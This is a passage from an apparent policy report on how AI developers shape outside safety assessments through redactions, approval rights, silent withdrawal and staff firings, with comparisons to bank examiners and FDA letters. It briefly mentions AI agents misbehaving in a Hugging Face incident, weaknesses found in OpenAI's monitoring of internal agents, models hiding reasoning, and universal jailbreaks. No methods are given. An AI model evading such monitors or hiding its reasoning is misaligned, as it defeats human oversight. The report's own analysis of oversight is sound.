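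People who share an office and a circle of friends may be reluctant to accuse one another of carelessness. They may also share assumptions, so an argument that would puzzle a stranger sounds reasonable to all of them. But few people understand advanced AI well enough to assess it, and most of them have worked or studied with someone at a developer. If social ties were strictly banned, most of the remaining assessors could be people a developer can easily mislead.

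Gyges has three further objections:

- **Staff.** METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.
- **Money.** Gyges counts the free tokens that METR accepts from developers as a form of payment. METR's recent funding, Gyges adds, includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which got the money from Coefficient Giving. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.
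- **Authority.** Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes.

The point about staff is weaker than it looks, because JPMorgan had roughly 260,000 employees in 2012 and the Comptroller's 65 examiners amounted to one for every 4,000. Six assessors at a company of a few thousand is a much higher ratio, though they have less experience and no agency backing them. On money, Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the RAND grant for METR. The sum is also modest compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months of 2026. But some of METR's income does seem to come indirectly from Anthropic's investors, and readers of METR's reviews would want to know that.

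The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, since METR has no legal power over Anthropic. But Gyges goes too far in treating real bank supervisors as the opposite case. The New York Fed had every legal power it needed, and its own staff still told Beim that it deferred to the banks. Personal connections can also compromise bank supervision. In 2014 Goldman hired Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner, who then obtained confidential supervisory documents from a friend still working at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid New York State's financial regulator $50 million.

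Gyges wrote before METR had published anything from its new position inside Anthropic. Seven weeks later, METR said publicly that Anthropic's August report understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that METR can't check the company at all. One strict report doesn't settle the matter, because sympathy for the company would be most likely to affect close judgements, which outsiders can't see. METR could partly meet the objection by having an accounting firm review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, as Gyges suggested. It could also rotate the six people if it can find enough others who know the work.

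### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors also depend on employees willing to help them. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company suspected them of passing confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

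Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, when they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. Their report, published in late August, described how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. He said that talking to METR had been his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

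Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to it for her work and the company's technicians had never removed that access. All three called the stated reasons unconvincing and believed OpenAI had punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside assessor. In an internal memo, OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including one to keep working with outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

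The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can't let employees decide which secrets to share, and OpenAI may have withheld details for privacy reasons. But it has not published a specific example, and Korbak's role required him to pass information to METR, so the difference between doing that job and breaking the rules must have been small. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI announced its new agreement with METR about six weeks later.

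The greater risk to future assessments is that the remaining employees will be afraid to speak openly to assessors. An engineer who has read about Korbak's dismissal may answer an assessor's questions as narrowly as possible, even if OpenAI had good grounds for it. The assessor would then have a desk and a laptop but learn little beyond what the company had already chosen to share. OpenAI could reduce this fear by stating in writing what staff may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

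## Editing, redacting and withdrawing before publication

Developers get a chance to read anything an assessor learns inside their company before it is made public. Between August 2025 and November 2026, METR moved unevenly from agreements that let a developer approve METR's whole text to ones that let the developer only remove information. This change reduced developers' power over conclusions somewhat, but they kept nearly all of their power over evidence.

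### OpenAI approves the GPT-5 report

METR could not publish its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 until OpenAI had reviewed and approved the text. OpenAI says it reviews such reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check gives a company more scope to object, because it can dispute any sentence in the draft, including the conclusions, rather than only those that reveal confidential information. It also catches real mistakes, so an assessor would be unwise to refuse it. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published set no deadline for its response and don't require it to give reasons. A developer with those rights could hold up a report by not replying, though nobody has reported that OpenAI did so.

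The details and wording of the checklist of assurances are probably the most serious loss among the passages that Sato listed as removed. METR was relying on the assurances for facts it couldn't test itself, so their exact wording matters. For example, "We did not train the model to hide its reasoning" is a much stronger statement than "We know of no training that would have led the model to hide its reasoning", but a reader who sees only a paraphrase may not be able to tell which one the company gave.

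Sato thought the review was reasonable for a public post that METR never meant as formal oversight. Only METR and OpenAI have seen the uncut text, so outsiders have to trust that the cuts didn't change the conclusions or tone.

One of OpenAI's contract excerpts lifts confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. If METR's agreement has the same clause, METR could publish some of the missing material in the summer of 2027, though newer models will have largely replaced GPT-5 by then.

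### The four-company pilot

The *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 followed a different procedure, which METR described in a footnote. The four companies first gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report only after the companies had made these decisions.

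The companies had no right to approve that report, so none of them could block it or rewrite its verdict. Their position was strongest earlier, while METR was waiting for them to approve their facts. Until a company had approved something, it could leave the pilot without the public ever learning that it had joined, and METR would have lost everything it had learned there. This gave each company leverage while the two sides were settling what could be published.

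Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective call. At the start of the report, METR states that, apart from the redactions it notes, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. A footnote adds that companies also removed "a number of interesting pieces of color supporting our key claims" without any such note. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only the first would probably underestimate how much the companies removed.

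METR's relatively high bar for contesting redactions could also deprive readers of evidence. Suppose a company asks to remove 20 details and the assessor thinks five of the requests are unjustified. An assessor with a low bar would contest all five, while one with a high bar would contest only the one that would weaken its main conclusion. The verdict would be the same, but readers would lose four pieces of evidence that the company had no good reason to keep secret.

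METR left out unflattering claims only if they were both shaky and peripheral, and a careful editor might have cut the same sentences for length. METR doesn't say whether it applied the same standard to flattering claims. If it kept flattering claims that were equally shaky and peripheral, the report would lean towards the companies even though each cut was defensible.

Avoiding comparisons between the companies has a different drawback. Suppose three of four companies monitor their AI agents well and the fourth does it badly. If a report describes them only as a group, all four share the blame, and the fourth has less reason to improve. But a company that expected to come last in a public ranking might never have joined a voluntary pilot.

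METR says in the footnote that it stands by its claims and conclusions, an assurance that serves its own interest. Its admission that it held back criticism is believable because an organisation that depends on donations and its reputation gains little from telling readers this. The admission is good evidence of influence on peripheral parts of the report, but not that METR softened a conclusion. METR also wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public.

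### Leaving without a trace

If companies can withdraw silently, the published results can mislead readers even when the assessor edits nothing. Suppose 12 companies join an assessment, six get bad results, and three of those six withdraw. The assessor then publishes nine results, three of them bad, and a reader concludes that a third of the companies have a problem when half do.

In general, if a share *p* of companies have a bad result and a share *w* of those withdraw, the share of bad results among the published ones is

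*p*(1 − *w*) / (1 − *pw*).

If half of all results are bad (*p* = 0.5), bad results make up 50 percent of those published when none are withdrawn, 33 percent when half of the bad ones are withdrawn, and 9 percent when nine in ten are. Every published result is still accurate, so the distortion comes entirely from which results appear, as with rating shopping.

Disclosing the withdrawals fixes much of this problem. If the assessor reports that three companies withdrew, even without naming them, readers can work out that between three and six of the 12 had a bad result, or 25 to 50 percent. The lower figure assumes that all three had good results and left for another reason, such as a security worry or a staff shortage. The upper figure assumes that all three were hiding bad results. Readers who think that companies with good results seldom leave will settle near the upper figure, which is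 right in this example. Knowing when each company left would also help, because one that withdrew before testing began was at least not reacting to the assessor's findings.

Naming the companies that withdraw would also change their behaviour. If readers assume the worst about any company that withdraws, one with a mediocre result will prefer to publish it. Once the mediocre results are public, readers think even worse of the companies still missing, so the best of those has a reason to publish too. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that, under ideal conditions, this pressure leads nearly everyone to disclose. One condition is that readers know who has a result to disclose, which they don't if companies can withdraw without being named.

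Nobody outside the pilot can tell whether any company withdrew in the spring of 2026. If six companies had joined and two had left, the public would have seen the same four names. METR could not easily reassure readers on this point, because keeping withdrawals secret also requires silence when nobody withdraws. If it announced that nobody had withdrawn whenever that was true, a later report without the announcement would reveal that somebody had.

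A list of published assessments has the same gap. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of METR's past model evaluations as either a partnership with the developer or done without the company's involvement. This shows which evaluations had the developer's cooperation, but a partnership that broke down halfway would not appear on the list. Medical researchers addressed a similar problem by registering clinical trials before the results were in. An AI assessor could likewise announce each assessment when it starts. METR did something similar when Anthropic let it say that a review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report was under way.

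METR offered companies the option to withdraw silently to get them to take part, which may have been a reasonable concession for a first attempt. Nine results out of 12 are more informative than none, provided that readers know some may be missing, and METR did at least tell them about the option.

### What Anthropic redacted in November 2026

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had stronger terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, though Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

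Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covered almost everything of interest about its internal research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative.

METR responded with a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the hidden items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much training methods have improved, apart from any increase in computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says it has described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, in the table or elsewhere in the text, although some were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed.

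These redactions weakened the public support for METR's main finding. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The public benchmark estimate of 1.9 times covers only Anthropic's own models, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. A sceptic who sees only the public figures could reasonably estimate a smaller speed-up than METR did, and cannot check whether the redacted evidence would change that estimate.

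Mowshowitz noticed the same problem with METR's claim that it had observed no bottlenecks that would stop research from accelerating further. Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind this claim. He took METR to be implying that the case it could not publish was stronger than the published one. He wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

The redactions left intact the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but took away readers' means of checking it. A wish to bury bad news doesn't explain the redactions very well. Anthropic's chief executive had warned in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and its co-founder McCandlish publicly agreed with many of METR's conclusions. The finding also reached a wide audience through Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating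 AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story that led with it.

Anthropic also withdrew one part of the exercise midway. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about the split, so Anthropic can't have been reacting to one, but it knew its own figures and could have been reacting to those. Commercial caution would also explain the decision, since Anthropic lists information about computing power as commercially sensitive. Because METR disclosed the withdrawal, readers know that how Anthropic divided its computing power is still an open question.

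METR volunteered that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### Publication terms compared

The table shows who controls what in five arrangements. The entries on delay at OpenAI are based on its announcement of its four November 2026 agreements. The row for METR at Anthropic reflects the approach METR published in October 2026.

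| Arrangement | Advance sight | Grounds for redaction | Delay | Veto | Results on internal-only models | Right to say that redactions mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Full text | Confidentiality and factual accuracy | No deadline for approval | Yes | Only with written permission | None in the excerpts |
| METR's four-company pilot | Draft one week ahead | Any non-public information about the company | None | None over the report, but silent exit before approving facts | If the company approves | Yes, where METR judges them highly relevant |
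| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Any non-public information | Unclear | None | Yes, subject to redaction | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request one | None | No | Yes, if they meaningfully affected conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Yes | Confidential information; remarks by staff need confirmation | OpenAI can request one | None | Unclear | Yes, as part of explaining the limits of the work |

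The trend away from vetoes has exceptions. As late as June 2026, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could have vetoed two of METR's other reviews that year. Anthropic has also brought in the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, both with less access and more limited rights to publish than METR.

The column on internal-only models may matter most over the next year or two. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement forbids it to publish results about such models. METR's work at Anthropic illustrates what such a ban can hide. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could mean that progress jumped once, with the release of the Mythos model, and otherwise continued as before. Scores from unreleased models rule out that explanation,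 and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR could not have published those scores under Transluce's terms.

Transluce, which is studying deception and manipulation rather than speed, could face the same difficulty. If it found that the internal model deceived people more often than the released ones, its public report would still cover only the released ones. However, Transluce could say publicly that the restrictions had affected its conclusions, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would see the full findings.

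The October approach gives METR a similar right to warn readers. Such a warning is much better than silence, but it can be ambiguous. An assessor could write "Our conclusion depends partly on redacted evidence" whether the hidden evidence makes the risk look larger or smaller. If the assessor could also say which, readers would know how to adjust their own estimates without seeing any redacted figures.

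A developer can also benefit greatly from the power to request a delay. If Transluce's first report came out several months late, readers would learn about its limits only after Transluce and the developer had settled the terms of the fuller assessment planned for early 2027.

### The case for redaction

Some information should stay out of a public report, at least for a time. Bot Mutiny also mentions a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Publishing the details at once would have shown attackers, and perhaps the agents themselves, how to avoid detection. OpenAI says it has since patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Such a flaw needs to stay secret only until someone fixes it. Researchers who find ordinary software flaws often give the company a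 fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish. The letter that the AI Evaluator Forum organised in September also asked for time limits on redactions.

McCandlish conceded that the November cuts made METR's work harder to check. His argument that the details could speed up other developers is strongest for material such as estimates of algorithmic progress, which might show a competitor which lines of research are productive. It is weaker for evidence about safeguards, because publishing that evidence is partly meant to help rivals. As Cotra explains, competing companies find it hard to exchange detailed information privately, for social and legal reasons, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what each publishes. A redaction clause that covers everything non-public applies equally to both kinds of information.

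Anthropic's argument for secrecy also depends on there being a race to develop advanced AI. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly and let each other see all AI research. Under such an agreement, the argument would lose most of its force, because governments could ban a dangerous line of research as soon as they saw it. Without an agreement, a company that published a faster way to train models could not control who used it.

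Redaction disadvantages the assessor as well as readers. Cotra thinks METR published enough from its investigation of the Hugging Face incident for a careful reader to interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Outsiders can't do that with the November assessment. Access to the data once let METR catch Anthropic counting a missing survey answer as a "no". Nobody outside the two organisations can check METR's own work on the redacted evidence for similar mistakes, and METR can't use that evidence to answer critics who think it is too friendly to Anthropic or too alarmed.

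A developer can also withhold evidence by never putting it in the draft, and an assessor asked to check redactions will miss it. For its 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the public version was misleading. The automated research section of the February 2026 risk report, by contrast, relied heavily on private tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of their results. METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, and that it had not reviewed whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

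### What drug companies left out

Drug regulation is an example of what can happen when the party being assessed decides what the public hears. When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. The agency long treated these letters as confidential, so patients, doctors and investors depended on the company's own announcement.

Peter Lurie and colleagues, who worked at the FDA and could read the letters, compared 61 of them from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases and published the results in the *BMJ* in 2015. The letters contained 687 separate statements about the applications, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14 percent. In about two cases out of five, the public got none of the FDA's reasons from a company press release, because the company either issued no release (11 rejections) or issued one that repeated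 none of the agency's points (13 rejections).

The 14 percent figure exaggerates the concealment, since press releases are short and the letters include many technical points of little interest outside the company. But brevity and technical detail can't explain the most serious omissions. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who had taken the drug, and only one of the seven companies mentioned this in a press release. Of the 32 letters that called for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, companies disclosed that request in press releases for 19.

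The rejection letters that the FDA released in July 2025 covered only drugs it had since approved. That batch had the same defect as an assessment that doesn't disclose withdrawals, because it left out the drugs that were still unapproved. In September 2025 the agency added 89 letters about drugs it had not approved, and said it would publish new letters soon after sending them. It still removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publication. The public can now read the FDA's reasons in the FDA's own words, whatever the company chooses to announce.

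A system card is AI testing's closest equivalent to those press releases, since the developer writes it and decides how much of an outside assessor's work to include. METR's separate reports on Anthropic are closer to the FDA's published letters, except that the FDA makes its own cuts while Anthropic decides what METR must leave out. Nobody has yet compared the private and public texts in AI testing and counted the differences, as Lurie and colleagues did for drugs. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could do this once it has Transluce's unredacted findings. Readers would learn something even if the committee published only the number of findings that OpenAI had removed.

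### Has an assessor changed a conclusion on request?

There is no publicly documented case of an AI assessor changing a conclusion because a developer asked it to. The closest known episodes involve revisions after the developer supplied new information. During its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR obtained further private evidence, in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR's (2026) second review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report was milder than the first, but METR was assessing a revised report and reached the same overall conclusion.

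This absence of cases is only mildly reassuring. Nearly all the testimony comes from METR, which has been unusually open about its terms, and other assessors may have had different experiences. An assessor's early drafts would be the best evidence, but the confidentiality clauses in OpenAI's contract excerpts presumably cover them. Credit rating analysts' emails about lost deals became public several years after they were written, because a Senate subcommittee had the power to demand them. No one has yet used such a power to obtain drafts of an AI assessment.

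## Government testers and duties set by law

A government assessor might have little reason to soften its findings, because it doesn't have to win the next contract. State-chartered American banks offer a good test of this idea, because federal and state regulators take turns examining them.

### Two examiners for one bank

The rotation dates from a 1994 law that reduced duplicate inspections. An examination is due every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size, and ends with a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble).

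Agarwal and colleagues treated this rotation as a natural experiment, using data from 1996 to 2010. Comparisons between regulators are usually misleading, because a bank partly chooses its regulator when it chooses its charter, and a shaky bank may choose a lenient one. Under the rotation, regulators took turns on a fixed schedule regardless of the bank's finances, so a consistent difference in the ratings had to come from the examiners.

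State examiners lowered ratings about half as often as federal examiners did, and they partly undid the federal downgrades by raising ratings more often. A bank could drop from 1 to 2 under a federal examiner and return to 1 under a state examiner the next year. The gap was widest for management quality, the part of the rating that leaves the most room for judgement. The true gap may be larger, because banks seem to have tidied their books before federal examinations.

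Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were lenient mainly because they were concerned about the local economy, not because they hoped for jobs at the banks. They were more lenient where unemployment was high, and so were state departments short of money and trained staff. States also reversed federal downgrades and were most lenient in hard times, when a thorough examination matters most. They would have had no reason to do either if the state and federal agencies had been playing good cop and bad cop to get more information out of the banks.

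The leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were much more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and banks that had received relatively generous state ratings were more likely to fail later. A weak local economy could produce both lenient examiners and failing banks, so the finding about states is less convincing than the finding about individual banks.

State bank examiners had legal powers that no AI assessor in Britain or America has, and they were still lenient. They faced some commercial pressure, because a bank can switch to a national charter, and state departments advertised their "accessibility" to discourage banks from switching. But they seem to have been lenient mostly because they, like the banks, wanted a healthy local economy. A government that hopes to attract AI companies, or to beat another country in AI, could give its testers a similar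 motive.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the two best-known government testers of advanced models. Developers give both access voluntarily, and neither has the legal power to delay a release.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, describes the institute as partly a "constructive partner" to developers. The institute aimed to report its results to the company before release, and considered the science too young to certify any model as safe. It wanted a version of each model trained to help with any request, the ability to switch off the safeguards, and a promise that the developer would not log its tests. A quick automated assessment took one or two weeks, including the report,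 while the most thorough kind could take several weeks.

Before receiving a model, the institute would write down its methods, its scoring rules and a draft report, including the kinds of headline claims it expected to make. This practice could make softening easier to spot. If the final report used milder language for the same results, a colleague could ask why, and so could readers if the institute published the plan alongside the report.

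The British government also has other business with these companies. In July 2025, for example, it signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in British computing infrastructure and closer work with the institute. Nobody has shown that such deals affected a test result, but they may give the government an economic interest similar to the state examiners' concern for the local economy.

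CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which it had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

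Those conditions are better than most private assessors get, but the announcement mentions no right for CAISI to publish its findings. It describes sharing information and encouraging "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that much of the work is advising the developer and other parts of government. The commerce secretary has also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for AI testing, a role that depends on staying on good terms with the companies it tests.

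### A jailbreak found, and a fix left unchecked

The British institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 are evidence that a government tester can publish unwelcome results. The institute called the model the most capable in the world at individual hacking tasks. In six hours, its experts also found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting past the model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests.

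OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI released the model anyway, and was not obliged to wait for a second test or act on its result.

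The fix may still have worked. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, accepted that the new safeguards might be sound and that OpenAI had other defences, such as monitoring users' requests. But after learning of the problems the institute had found, the public had only OpenAI's word that they were fixed. The institute hadn't softened its findings. OpenAI could launch without the institute's confirmation, and it evidently preferred going without a final report to delaying the launch.

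### Reports on American and Chinese models

CAISI can test a model without any agreement if the developer has released it for anyone to download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI used the phrase "shortcomings and risks" in the title of its announcement, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance.

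CAISI's reports on American models have been more restrained. In November 2024, while still under its earlier name, CAISI published a joint report with the British institute on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the American tests. The report said this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, which is true but also makes the result sound less alarming. The report had no political commentary like that accompanying the DeepSeek results.

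The contrast between the two reports doesn't prove that CAISI is lenient with its partners. The American models may really have been much safer by 2025, since the gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large to be a matter of wording. The reports also came from different years and administrations and used different tests. CAISI could describe DeepSeek's weaknesses without revealing confidential information, because anyone can examine a downloadable model. Details about an American company's safeguards, however, might help attackers before the company had fixed them. The difference in tone could also mean that CAISI exaggerated DeepSeek's faults, rather than that it played down Anthropic's. The US government has a motive to exaggerate because it sees China as a rival, and CAISI has little reason to hold back because it doesn't need DeepSeek's cooperation.

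A fairer comparison would use the same tests on released models from both countries and have someone who didn't know the developers' names write up the results. It would also need the unpublished evaluations, because CAISI has published reports on only a small part of its work. If it tends to publish its findings about Chinese models and keep those about American models private, readers will get a distorted picture even if every report is accurate.

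### What the law compels

The two institutes rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily, but some developers now also have legal duties. The table compares the main laws and pledges as of early December 2026.

| Rule or pledge | Does it compel access? | Does it protect an assessor's right to publish? | Does it punish misleading statements? | Does it protect staff who speak up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
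| EU AI Act | Yes, for the EU's AI Office | No | Yes, if made to the AI Office | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes | Yes, for certain safety staff |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Yes | No new protection |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| White House Accord | No, but companies promise to use an outside auditor or evaluator | No | No | No |
| Paris Call | No, but companies promise some support for outside tests | Only a general promise to publish "non-sensitive" findings | No | Governments promise confidential channels |

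The European Union has gone furthest. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and its AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can also require access to the model, including its source code if necessary. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion for refusing access.

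In the earlier bargaining example, a developer that had little to lose by walking away could hold out for a milder score. A fine of that size makes walking away from the AI Office very expensive. The office can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, much as the US Food and Drug Administration can order a change to a drug's label under powers it gained in 2007.

The office may struggle to use these powers fully. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With so few people, it will often have to rely on developers' explanations. The lenient state banking departments also tended to be short of staff. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Brando Benifei,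 a lawmaker who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The law does less for private assessors. METR can't use the AI Office's powers to enter a company. But developers that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for an evaluator and found none. They also agree to give the AI Office any outside evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control of publishing their own findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

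The code recognises that assessors have an interest in publishing but gives them no right to publish, so a contract that requires the developer's approval would still bind them. The AI Office also has to protect trade secrets, so it could learn of a serious problem and tell the public very little. But a developer that persuaded an assessor to soften a public report would run a risk if the office could obtain the original results, and giving the office misleading information is itself an offence.

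The office also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and EU law protects people from retaliation if they report violations of the act. The channel is open to people who work with developers, who could include embedded assessors as well as employees.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though it can comply by reporting that it used none.

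This makes it slightly harder for a developer to break off talks with its only assessor, because it must then either find another or publish a report that leaves readers wondering why there was no assessor. But the law doesn't clearly require the developer to name an assessor that left halfway or to explain the dispute, so withdrawing silently keeps some of its advantage.

SB 53 also covers redactions in the documents it requires. A company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years, so a later investigation could examine it. The rule doesn't apply to an outside assessor's own report, where a developer's redactions depend on the contract.

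Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. For a company with billions in revenue, a public accusation from the attorney general would probably hurt more than the fine. The rule would be easier to apply to an invented favourable finding than to an accurate sentence that leaves out an important doubt, such as Anthropic's statement that its research had not yet sped up "by a factor of 2".

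SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for dealing with serious safety risks if they report a grave danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who takes the same concern to an embedded assessor, such as METR or Apollo Research, doesn't get this protection, even if the company invited the assessor in. Two of the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October were in roughly this kind of dispute. The law therefore does little to reassure other employees about talking to an assessor.

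New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The act doesn't require companies to let in outside assessors.

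Both states require companies to follow their published safety plans but largely leave them to check their own compliance. An Illinois bill would have gone further by having someone verify compliance. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, endorsed the bill in April, according to Transformer.

### Washington's voluntary rules

The US federal government has no comparable law. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework in which developers can give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses that the framework is voluntary and that a release doesn't depend on government approval. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said that doing so would chill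 free speech and innovation.

Thirty days would be generous compared with the time many private assessors have had, but a developer can offer fewer days or stay out. Outsiders also can't easily tell what taking part involves. In August, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with a select group of companies. If the public doesn't know which companies joined or what they agreed to, a company faces few consequences for leaving.

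Federal securities law is stricter, and it may have made Anthropic franker in its stock market filings than in its August risk report. But the law protects investors, and a risk that matters greatly to the public may not always matter to them.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have under the accord: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

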